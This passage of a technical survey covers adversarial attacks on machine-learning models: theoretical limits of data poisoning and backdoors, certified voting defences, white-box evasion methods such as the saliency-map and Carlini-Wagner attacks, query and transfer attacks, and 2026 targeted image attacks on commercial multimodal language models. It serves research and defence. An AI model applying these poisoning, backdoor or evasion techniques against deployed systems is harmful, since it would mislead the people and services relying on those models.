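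$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

More data or computing power does not help. By their own rough reading, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% bad data.

In a simplified version of the argument, 100 of 1,000 correctly labelled photographs show a rare sign that could mean either "go" or "stop", and nothing else in the data reveals which. The attacker adds 100 photographs of the same sign with the opposite label. The learner now has 100 examples of each label and no way to distinguish the correct ones, so whichever meaning it picks could be wrong. If it is, the learner misclassifies the sign every time. The sign makes up 10% of real inputs, so the error rate is 10%. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 training examples, or 9.1%.

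By the same bound, an attacker who corrupts a share $\eta$ of the training data can force an error of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small. The attacker can't force more than this against a good learner. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), a learner that picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the poisoned data comes arbitrarily close to this error, given enough examples and a class of models that contains the right one. Forcing a 30% error on such a learner requires corrupting about 23% of the data, or about 230,000 examples out of a million.

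Blanc also proves that learners can halve their worst-case error by giving some of their answers at random. For the rare sign above, a coin flip would halve the error in the worse of the two worlds. In a model called nasty noise, a stronger attacker sees the clean training set first and chooses which examples to corrupt. That attacker can force an error of $2\eta$ on deterministic predictors and $1.5\eta$ on randomised ones. Even so, forcing a 30% error requires corrupting at least 150,000 examples out of a million.

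How much noise a learner can tolerate depends heavily on whether an adversary chooses it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts nasty and malicious noise, which are both adversarial, with random label errors, under which many efficient algorithms can still learn to arbitrarily high accuracy at any noise rate below one half.

For a million training examples, the theorems give a few thousand replacements for failure on one chosen input and at least 150,000 for a 30% error over all inputs. This reverses the order in the 2018 chart for poisoning, if "any error" there means error in general. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger figure assumes the best possible learner, and an ordinary network may suffer serious damage from much less poison. The smaller figure applies to any deterministic learner, but only to inputs it already sometimes gets wrong.

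### "Confidence" as the chance of a good model

Another result of Mahloujifar and colleagues seems to make indiscriminate poisoning just as easy. They show that an attacker can cut a learner's "confidence" to almost zero with about $\sqrt{m}$ replacements. Confidence here is the probability, over random draws of the training set, that the learner produces a model whose overall error is below some fixed level. It is unrelated to confidence reduction in the four-goal ranking. A learner can have 99% confidence in this sense while the model it produces gives its answer on a particular stop sign a probability of 51%.

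Suppose 99 out of 100 clean training sets of a million examples produce a model with less than 5% error. By the same formula as before, an attacker can reduce this share to 1 in 100 with 3,035 correctly labelled replacements. The model's error is then almost certain to be at least 5%, but it may be only 5.1%.

If the attacker wants an error of 30%, $\varepsilon$ in the formula is the probability that clean training gives a model that poor. For a sound learner with plenty of data, that probability shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If it is $e^{-cm}$ for some constant $c$, then $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is $cm$, and the number of replacements becomes at least $\sqrt{c}\,m$, a fixed share of the data. The $\sqrt{m}$ attack is therefore compatible with the linear bound of Kearns and Li, because a small push past a threshold that the learner sometimes misses anyway takes only on the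 order of $\sqrt{m}$ replacements, while serious damage to overall accuracy takes a number proportional to $m$.

### How many inputs a targeted attacker can reach

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that poisoning $\sqrt{m}$ of $m$ training examples is not enough to break every prediction. The attacker knows the test input in advance and can replace $b$ of the training examples. If $b$ is a vanishing share of $m$, as $\sqrt{m}$ is, any class of models that can be learned from clean data can still be learned under attack, and the learner still gets most test inputs right. If $b$ is a fixed share of $m$, the attacker can drive the error towards 100% for some simple classes.

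One of their methods is to train on only $\sqrt{m/b}$ randomly selected examples. With a million examples and 1,000 replacements, that is about 32 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is about 3%. The attacker can't target the sample without knowing the learner's random choices. But the learner discards nearly all of its data, so the method makes sense only if $m$ is enormous or the task is easy.

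Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* why this does not contradict the $\sqrt{m}$ attack. Attacks based on concentration amplify the error on a given test input, say from 0.01 to 0.5, but do not determine what fraction of inputs is vulnerable. A good learner has an appreciable chance of failure on only a few inputs, so the attacker's target may not be one of them.

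Hanneke and colleagues then work out that fraction for binary classifiers. If the model class contains a model that is always right, the best learner can hold the error to the order of $d\eta$, where $\eta$ is the corrupted share and $d$ is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a model class is by the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

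An example with ten rare road signs shows where the factor $d$ comes from. Each sign makes up 0.2% of a million photographs, and the meaning of one gives no information about the others. An attacker who replaces 1,000 of the 2,000 photographs of one sign with the same pictures under the opposite label leaves the learner with equally many examples of each label for that sign. If the attacker knows beforehand which sign the car will meet, they can do this to any of the ten, so 2% of all inputs are vulnerable. An indiscriminate attacker must use one poisoned training set for all inputs, so the same 1,000 examples can spoil only one sign, or 0.2% of inputs, a tenth as many.

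Targeted attacks are even stronger when the data is noisy. Suppose half the photographs of one sign have one label and half have another, so that even the best learner is wrong half the time. If the learner predicts the majority label, an attacker who knows the correct answer for the test photograph can alter about 1,500 of a million examples to make the wrong label the majority, as with the coin tosses. The learner is then wrong nearly every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, on some noisy data, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to have an error rate at least twice the lowest achievable.

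Randomness can limit the damage. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study a learner that picks a model at random, favoring models that make fewer training errors. Its answers shift gradually as the data change, so the attacker gains much less by tipping a majority. The error above the unavoidable level is then of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, which they prove is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. A learner can achieve this even if the attacker sees its random bits in advance. More data does not improve this bound if the corrupted share stays the same.

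The table compares these results for an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. The last two rows use $d=10$ and omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Attacker's goal | Conditions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Error over all inputs (Kearns and Li; Blanc) | Malicious noise | 0.1%, or 0.05% with a randomised learner |
| Error over all inputs (Blanc) | Nasty noise | 0.2%, or 0.15% with a randomised learner |
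| Error on an input known in advance (Hanneke and colleagues) | Some model is always right | About 1% |
| Error on an input known in advance (Chornomaz and colleagues) | Noisy data, randomised learner | About 10% above the unavoidable error |

For large neural networks, $d$ is so big that $d\eta$ exceeds one even when the corrupted share $\eta$ is tiny, so the formulas place no limit on the attacker. They are more useful for showing which kind of attack is harder than for predicting how much poisoned data a real system can tolerate.

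### Partitioning the data and voting

Hanneke and colleagues reach their bound by splitting the training data into groups, training a model on each and combining the models' predictions by vote. With a million examples and 0.1% corruption, their method gives about 7,000 groups of 143 examples. The attacker's 1,000 examples can appear in at most a seventh of the groups. Larger groups would make each model more accurate but leave fewer clean models to outvote the poisoned ones.

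*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave an earlier, practical version for neural networks. It assigns each example to one of $k$ groups by hashing the example's content. Because the assignment doesn't depend on the other examples, inserting or deleting one example changes only one group, and so at most one vote. Every prediction therefore has a certificate, a number of insertions and deletions that provably cannot change it.

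Suppose that 1,000 models vote on a sign, with 700 for "stop", 200 for "speed limit" and 100 for "yield". Each vote the attacker moves from "stop" to "speed limit" closes the gap by two, so moving 250 votes produces a tie at 450 each, and the system's tie-breaking rule determines whether the attacker needs one more. An attack must insert or delete at least about 250 examples to change the answer. Altering an existing photograph can move it to another group, so it counts as both a deletion and an insertion, and about 125 alterations could be enough.

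To change the answer to "yield", the attacker has to move 300 votes from "stop" to "yield", which leaves both with 400. The certificate against this error is therefore 20% higher than the certificate against any error. An attacker who wants "speed limit" doesn't have to move more votes than one who wants any error, because "speed limit" is the nearest wrong answer. The gap can be much wider. With votes of 400, 390 and 210, moving about 5 votes can change the answer, but to make the third class win, the attacker has to move about 124 votes, taking some from each of the other two.

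These numbers are floors. An attacker with one example in a group may not be able to change that group's model, let alone make it vote for a chosen class, so the smallest attack that works could be much larger. Levine and Feizi report how many changes they could certify for at least half of the test images in three standard datasets:

| Dataset | Inserted or deleted examples | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
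| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | 9 | Over 300 |
| German road signs | 20 | 176 |

The certificates for flipped labels are higher because the defender can trust the images. Each model can then learn from all the images and use labels only from its own group. Against arbitrary poison, the guarantee for CIFAR-10 covers nine examples in a training set of 50,000, because a network trained on a small part of that set is not very accurate and the votes are close.

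Evasion has certificates of the same kind, which guarantee that no change to an input below a given size will alter the model's answer. An earlier method by Levine and Feizi certifies the median image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes to 16 pixels, but a minimum number of pixels cannot be compared with a minimum number of poisoned photographs.

Voting also protects against backdoors, because the certificate for a stop sign with a yellow square on it holds like the certificate for any other test input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work without poisoned training data, since a trigger that works on a cleanly trained model is an evasion attack.

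An undefended model can be much easier to backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough. In the linear case, the attacker knows the model's architecture and learning algorithm and adds one training example with a strong enough signal in a chosen direction. Training on it makes the model respond to that direction. With high probability, the attacker can then get a chosen answer on every clean input, but must add a matching patch each time. In a system of 1,000 voting models, the same example would affect one vote.

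### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that the harder a task is to learn, the less poison any defence can survive. If the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. With a million training examples, the limit would be of the order of 1,000 poisoned examples for a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, and of the order of 10,000 for a task that takes 100.

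The intuition is that a learner needs $n$ clean examples to learn the task, but once $N/n$ of the $N$ examples are bad, a random sample of $n$ contains one bad example on average, so the learner can no longer count on the sample being clean.

Wang and colleagues prove the rule for several idealised tasks. In one, the learner can already tell which photographs show the same kind of sign and only has to learn the name of each of the $k$ kinds. It needs about $k$ examples, and the attacker has to poison about a $1/k$ share of the data. In another, every input has its own unrelated label, and the learner has to memorise them all. With 10,000 such inputs, the attacker needs to poison only about one example in 10,000 to make the learner mislabel one of them. The third proof covers classes whose points follow a Gaussian distribution around unknown centres. Beyond such cases, the rule remains a conjecture.

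If it is true, partitioning and voting are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn efficiently. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by using augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, to help the models make better use of their data. Certified robustness doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on German road signs, with no loss of accuracy.

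The conjecture is about attacks that aim to cause any error on one input, and which succeed if the learner becomes no more likely to be right than if it guessed among the classes. It doesn't extend easily to overall error. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates what indiscriminate attacks can do, because poison that works on one test input may have no effect on another, and the attacker can't necessarily combine the poison for both. The ten rare signs above are an example.

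For very large training sets, $N/n$ is greater than $\sqrt{N}$, so the conjecture appears to imply more safety than the concentration theorem allows. The difference again comes from the starting probability of failure. When thousands of well-trained models vote, the majority has an exponentially small chance of being wrong on an easy input, and the concentration theorem then requires more than $N/n$ replacements.

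### Finding the attack, and whether real data are concentrated

A proof that a harmful training set exists near the clean one does not help an attacker find it, and there are far too many ways to replace 3,000 photographs out of a million to try them all. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds the replacements in polynomial time. Up to a constant factor, it needs no more replacements than the existence theorem does. It works whenever the initial probability of failure is not negligibly small, and in certain settings it also provides evasion attacks. The algorithm decides on each example using only the earlier ones, so the attacker no longer needs the whole training set in advance.

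A polynomial-time attack can still take very long, because the algorithm repeatedly tests whether a candidate training set would produce the desired failure, and the only general way to test this is to train a model on that set. For a network that takes weeks to train, even a few thousand such tests are impractical. Etesami and colleagues also prove that a simpler search, in which the attacker chooses all the tests beforehand, takes exponential time on average. They note that their attacks do not contradict known defences that limit a model's overall error, since the attacks raise the probability of one bad event.

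The other objection is that real inputs may not be concentrated. If all images fell into two tight clusters, far apart, and the model's mistakes all lay in one of them, no small change would move an image from the other cluster to a mistake, however many pixels the images had. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated, but they suggest how similar limits might be shown for images. If a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian noise, which is concentrated, the vulnerability may carry over from the noise to the images.

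The poisoning theorem does not assume that pixels are independent. It treats each photograph as a single value in a sequence of $m$ values, and such sequences are concentrated as long as the examples are drawn independently from the same source, whatever the photographs look like. Data from the web meet that condition only roughly, since websites copy from one another, but it is a much weaker assumption than independent pixels. The theoretical case that small attacks exist is therefore stronger for poisoning aimed at one chosen input than for evasion, even though evasion is usually easier to carry out.

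## How evasion experiments measure the cost of each goal

Attackers who can see inside a network need to change far fewer pixels than the upper bounds of 85 and 104 that the concentration theorems give for a 28 by 28 image. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues changed 32 pixels on average to make a network classify a handwritten digit as another digit of their choice. A year later, a stronger attack did the same with about 16.

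### The saliency-map attack

Suppose an attacker wants a network to read a handwritten 0 as a 7. Because they know the network's structure and weights, they can calculate how much each of its ten outputs would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Papernot and colleagues call the resulting table of derivatives, with 784 pixels and 10 classes, the forward derivative. The attack uses it to give each pixel $i$ a score for the target class $t$:

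$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial X_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \ne t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial X_i}\right|$$

A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the output for 7 or raise the combined output of the other nine digits. Brightening a high-scoring pixel therefore raises the output for 7 and lowers the combined output of the others, and at least one of these effects is large.

Very few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack scores pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel raises the target's output by 5 but raises the other outputs by 0.1, and a second pixel lowers the other outputs by 6 but lowers the target's by 0.5. Each pixel fails one test, but together they raise the target's output by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, which makes them a very good pair.

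The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search and recalculates the table. It repeats this until the network classifies the image as a 7 or the attack reaches its limit, 14.5% of the pixels in the main experiment. It never reverses a change, so it may not find the smallest change that works.

Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 digits, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other digits. Of the 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average. Each took less than a second. Darkening pixels succeeded less often, in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

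Participants recruited online also tried to read the altered digits. They named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly and about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, they named 71% correctly. The limit in the main experiment was therefore close to the point where an altered image stops being a fair test of the network.

The results above are all for source/target misclassification. Papernot and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on targeted misclassification, in which they started from a blank image and produced one input for each of the ten classes. A person could recognise the intended digit in four of the ten inputs (0, 2, 3 and 5), so those four are poor examples of fooling images.

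### Which digits are hard to turn into which

The average of 4.02% hides large differences between digits. Zeros, twos and eights were hard to turn into something else, while ones, sevens and nines were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. To compare pairs, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of turning source class $s$ into target class $t$ as

$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

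where $\tau$ is the success rate and $\varepsilon(s,t,\tau)$ is the average distortion at that success rate. In practice they ran the attack with nine distortion limits between 0.3% and 38.3%, plotted average distortion against success rate, and added up the area under the line joining the points.

For example, suppose the line starts at zero, passes through an average distortion of 2% at a success rate of one half, and ends at 6% when every attempt succeeds. The first half contributes 0.5 × 1 and the second 0.5 × 4, for a hardness of 2.5. The measure understates hardness when the attack often fails. If the success rate never rose above one half, the second part would be missing and the pair would score only 0.5. So the highest limits have to be large enough for nearly all attempts to succeed.

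Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack to find out why some pairs were harder. Hard pairs needed more distortion to leave the source class, but after that, the further distortion needed to reach the target was similar for all pairs. The researchers link this to the network's confidence, which is higher for some source classes than for others.

An attacker who wants any error succeeds as soon as the image leaves its source class. This experiment did not look for the shortest way to do that. Its attack steers towards a chosen target from the first pixel, and some targets can make the image take longer to leave its source class. The results therefore don't establish that most of the difficulty of causing a chosen error lies in causing any error at all, with a roughly fixed amount added for reaching the target.

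Papernot and colleagues also proposed a way to predict how hard an attack will be without running it. Their "adversarial distance" is one minus the share of pixels with a positive score in the first saliency map, so an image with few useful pixels is far from the target. They define a network's robustness as the smallest such distance over all images and targets, so the easiest targeted error determines the robustness of the whole network.

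### The nearest, a random and the farthest class

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the difference between goals more directly. They built three attacks, one for each of the usual distance measures. The attack for straight-line distance looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(X+\delta), \qquad f(X') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(X') - Z_t(X'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

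$Z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, and $f$ measures how far the score of the target class $t$ is below the highest score of any other class. If a stop sign scores 5 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield", and the attacker wants "yield", $f$ starts at 4 and reaches zero when "yield" ties for the top score. The constant $\kappa$ is the lead that the target class must have over every other class. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero except in their transfer experiments.

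The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the attack hardly changes the image, and if it is too large, the attack crosses the boundary with more distortion than it needs. A binary search finds a suitable value for each image.

Carlini and Wagner chose the target class in three ways. They picked a wrong class at random, or attacked every wrong class and kept either the one that needed the least distortion or the one that needed the most. The least distortion measures how much an attacker must change the input to cause misclassification when any wrong class will do.

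In a preliminary test on 1,000 handwritten digits, every attempt succeeded, and the mean distortion was 1.94 for the nearest class, 3.47 for a random class and 6.03 for the farthest. Turning one pixel from black to white is a distortion of 1. The finished attack, which restarts from several random points to avoid getting stuck, reduced the means to 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. The farthest class had needed 3.1 times as much distortion as the nearest, and this ratio fell to 1.9.

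The finished attacks also succeeded every time on three datasets. $L_0$ is the number of changed pixels, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and distance | Nearest class | Random class | Farthest class | Farthest ÷ nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, $L_0$ | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| Digits, $L_2$ | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
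| Digits, $L_\infty$ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_0$ | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, $L_0$ | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
| ImageNet, $L_2$ | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The goals rank in difficulty as their definitions require, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how the change is measured. On ImageNet, reaching the farthest class takes over a hundred times as many changed pixels as reaching the nearest, though those 5,200 pixels are still only 5.8% of the image. When the measure is the largest change to any pixel, the farthest class takes two and a half times as much as the nearest. That change is between two and three brightness levels out of 255, and a person would not see either it or the 5,200-pixel change.

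The gap is also wider with more classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so an image usually has at least one very similar class (another breed of dog, say) and others that have nothing in common with it. Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 randomly selected targets per image to save time, so the gap across all the classes is probably wider still.

The CIFAR-10 figures slightly overstate the gap. That network classified only 80% of the images correctly, and an image it already gets wrong counts as an error without any change. If a fifth of the images need no change, the average $L_2$ distortion for the rest is about 0.21 instead of 0.17, and the ratio drops from 3.0 to roughly 2.4. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network classified correctly.

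They also repeated the blank-image experiment, but this time none of the resulting digits was recognisable. The network already classified an entirely black image as a 1 and an entirely white one as an 8, so an attacker who wanted either answer and could submit any image would not need to alter anything. Targeted misclassification, third in the published order of goals, can therefore take less work than confidence reduction, which comes first.

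### How weak attacks widen the gap

Some of the difference in difficulty between goals comes from the attack, not the network. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$ on the digits before settling on one. A version with the same formula but with probabilities in place of raw scores succeeded on 80% of images when the target was the nearest class, 44% when it was a random class and 18% when it was the farthest. With raw scores, all three figures were 100%. Anyone who had tried only the version with probabilities would have concluded that most digits can't be turned into the farthest class.

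The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, shows the same pattern. On digits, it reached the nearest class every time, a random class 42% of the time and the farthest class never. A version with many small steps reached all three every time, with largest pixel changes of 0.14, 0.19 and 0.26. Reaching a chosen class can require more changes of direction, so an attack that takes one straight step is much more likely to miss it.

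Reports that chosen errors are very hard to cause are therefore somewhat suspect unless the attack was strong, because a failed attack doesn't show that no attack would succeed. The distortions in the table are also only upper limits on the smallest distortion needed, and a better search might narrow the gap further.

### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

An observation by Carlini and Wagner allows an estimate for confidence reduction, which they did not measure. For 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, they moved in a straight line from the original image to the altered one and found that the target's raw score changed almost linearly. Softmax turns this steady change into an S-shaped change in probability, which is flat at first and steep near the boundary.

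Suppose that only two classes are in contention and that the gap between their scores shrinks at a constant rate. To bring the model's confidence down from $p$ to $q$, the attacker has to cover this share of the distance to the point where the answer changes:

$$1 - \frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The table applies the formula to a car that brakes only if it is at least 80% sure of a stop sign.

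| Original confidence | Share of the distance needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 53% |
| 99% | 70% |
| 99.99% | 85% |
| 99.9999% | 90% |

Confidence reduction is the easier goal in every row, but only slightly when the model starts with very high confidence, as it did for the digits that Papernot and colleagues show, where every wrong class had a probability below one in a million. For such inputs, lowering the confidence to 80% takes most of the change needed to produce a wrong answer. The estimate applies to one straight path, and a real attacker might find a shorter one for lowering confidence alone.

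An attacker can also increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Raising $\kappa$ to 20 makes the attack continue until the target class's raw score leads every other by 20, and the model then assigns the wrong answer a probability above 99.9999%. This destroys the model's calibration, the property that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A system that refers low-confidence cases to a person would not refer an input like this.

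### Networks trained to resist attack

Defensive distillation was a prominent defence when Carlini and Wagner began their work. The developer trains one network, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design, and deploys the second. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a "temperature", typically 100, before applying softmax. The deployed network skips this division, so its scores are far larger than usual and its confidence is extremely high.

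In the original tests on digits, the saliency-map attack succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because the attacks had broken down. The probabilities of the wrong classes were so close to zero that the computer often rounded them to exactly zero, which left many older attacks with no slope to follow. Their own attack uses raw scores and still succeeded on every image:

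| Dataset and network, $L_2$ | Nearest class | Random class | Farthest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| Digits, distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Distillation slightly increased the distortion needed for every goal on digits and roughly doubled it on CIFAR-10. The proportional increase was largest for the goals that had needed the least distortion, so the relative gap between causing any error and causing the farthest error narrowed slightly on both datasets.

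The effect on confidence reduction is probably much greater. Multiplying a network's scores by 100 leaves the decision boundary in place but makes confidence fall far more steeply near it. By the formula above, an input classified with 95% confidence before the multiplication would stay above 80% until the attacker had covered more than 99% of the distance to the boundary. Reducing confidence would then require almost as large a change to the input as causing a misclassification.

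The episode also shows why people who test defences often run targeted attacks even if they only care whether the network makes any mistake. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack at every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. A single untargeted search follows whichever wrong class is nearest at the start and can get stuck before reaching it. With ten classes, a tester who runs nine targeted searches has nine chances to find a mistake.

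DeepFool, an attack built only to cause any error, needed an average distortion of 2.11 on ordinary digits, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 1.76 to produce a wrong class picked at random. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed 0.85, more than Carlini and Wagner's attack needed for the farthest class. An evaluator who relied on DeepFool would have greatly overestimated the network's resistance to any error. Carlini and Wagner's attack would have given a better estimate, even when aimed at a random wrong class.

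### What queries add to the cost

An attacker who can't see inside the model has to query it and learn from its outputs. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran the same tests on 29 query attacks, each with a targeted and an untargeted version. They fixed the amount of distortion allowed and recorded the success rate and the number of queries, so they measured the difficulty of a more demanding goal by queries and failures rather than by the size of the distortion.

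If the service returns probabilities, the attacker tries to close a gap. For any error, it is the gap between the correct class $y$ and the best wrong class:

$$\Delta_{\text{any}} = F_y(X') - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(X')$$

For a chosen error, it is the gap between the best other class and the target:

$$\Delta_{t} = \max_{j \ne t} F_j(X') - F_t(X')$$

The stop sign's probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the untargeted and targeted gaps both start at 88.9 points if the target is "speed limit". If the target is "yield", the targeted gap starts at 91.9 points. The difference is small, but an untargeted attacker can switch to whichever wrong class a query shows is closest, while a targeted attacker has to keep pursuing the same class even when another is closer.

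If the service returns only a label, the attacker starts with an input that already has a desired wrong label and gradually moves it towards the original image, using queries to check that the label is still one the attacker wants. Almost any unrelated image will work as the starting point if the attacker will accept any error, but a chosen error requires an input that the model already assigns to the chosen class, such as a photograph of a real speed-limit sign. Finding such an input is targeted misclassification, which is therefore the first step of source/target misclassification.

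For both goals, CISA did best when the attacker sees only labels, and MCG did best when the attacker sees probabilities. Both methods use a surrogate, a model the attacker owns and can inspect, to guess which changes are likely to work before testing them with queries. An attacker with a good surrogate therefore needs fewer queries for either goal.

The number of queries also depends heavily on the input. For the same untargeted goal, Zheng and colleagues found some photographs on which every label-only attack either failed or needed close to the limit of 10,000 queries, while other photographs needed few. The difficult photographs were far from any boundary with another class. They also found that attacks on two newer network designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, took more queries per success than attacks on the older ResNet and VGG. A targeted attack on an easy photograph could well need fewer queries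 than an untargeted attack on a difficult one.

### Whether the chosen answer carries over to another model

An attacker who prepares the altered image entirely on a surrogate needs no queries, but this once worked almost only when any wrong answer would do. In 2016, Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that images altered to cause any error on one ImageNet classifier often fooled others, but images altered to produce a chosen answer almost never produced that answer on a second model.

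A geometric explanation is plausible. An image that has just crossed the surrogate's boundary may well have crossed the other model's too, because both models learned roughly the same boundary for stop signs. The two models are less likely to assign the same class to the region just beyond it. For the attacker's chosen label to transfer, the image has to be far enough inside the target class that small differences between the models don't change the label.

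Carlini and Wagner tested how well adversarial images transfer between networks by raising $\kappa$, which forces the attacked network to favour the target class by a wider margin. They trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily until $\kappa$ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. Reaching that rate against a distilled network took a $\kappa$ of 40. The networks were small, shared the same design and had only ten classes, which makes it much easier than on ImageNet for one image to push both networks to the same class.

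Later work improved attacks for both goals, though not always with the same methods. Zheng and colleagues compared 30 transfer attacks. SIA, which applies many different transformations to the image while preparing the attack, was the best at causing an error of any kind. What they call the Bayesian attack, which fine-tunes the surrogate and then samples many slightly different versions of it, was the best at causing a chosen error. The strongest combination of two methods caused some error in 78.5% of attempts on average, with a single ResNet-50 as the main surrogate.

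Zheng and colleagues also studied what makes two models vulnerable to the same changes. Similar architecture mattered less than they expected. Attacks transferred easily between ConvNeXt and Swin, two model families that process images quite differently. Models with the same kind of training, including training to resist attacks, shared more weaknesses than models trained differently.

### Choosing what a commercial model sees

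By 2026, researchers had moved on to multimodal language models, which take an image and answer in words. In September, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models. Rates ranged from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell between 77% and 82%.

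In this targeted attack, the attacker takes one photograph, such as a butterfly, and chooses a second whose content the model should report instead, such as a person asleep among cats. The attacker uses three open models from the CLIP family as surrogates, which convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its description get similar numbers. The attack alters the butterfly photograph until its numbers resemble those of the second photograph and its caption. It uses several of the surrogates' later layers, whereas earlier methods used only the last, and penalises changes that work on one surrogate but not on the others.

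Preparing an image takes about four minutes on one consumer graphics card and no queries to the model under attack. But the attack may change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255, about ten times the distortion Carlini and Wagner needed to make an ImageNet network output a randomly chosen class when they could see the network's internals. Halving the limit to 8 levels reduced the average success rate on six of the commercial models from 81.4% to 47.7%.

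These models answer in sentences rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, so success is a matter of degree. Nie and colleagues had each model describe the altered image and the target image, then asked another language model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted a score above 0.5 as a success. They instructed the rating model to reserve scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective.

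This test is lenient. In one example, the original image showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese on water. Descriptions from several models mentioned geese or ducks beside a colourful dock, apparently a remnant of the fire engine. When Nie and colleagues raised the threshold towards 0.9, the success rate on many models fell almost to zero. The attack usually makes a model describe the target's main subject, but it rarely produces the same description that the target image would.

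Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) published similar results in October in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, using 100 pairs of images and a lower threshold of 0.3. Their attack first hides parts of the image to see which ones most affect a model's description, then concentrates the distortion on those parts. When they used the victim model for the first step, at about 121 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 97% of images with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they used an open model instead and sent the victim no queries, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%, only four to six percentage points lower.

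They also gave each target image three keywords and counted how many the victim's description mentioned or implied. The figures below are for the version with queries.

| What counts as success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| At least one keyword | 91% | 80% | 78% |
| At least two keywords | 39% | 29% | 28% |
| All three keywords | 22% | 17% | 13% |

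The altered images are the same in every row, so the drop comes entirely from requiring a more exact answer. With a classifier, a chosen error is one label out of ten or a thousand, but with a model that describes images, the attacker's goal can be as loose as "some animal" or as exact as "three sheep in a field". The four-goal scheme puts both in the same category, although the exact goal is several times harder to achieve.

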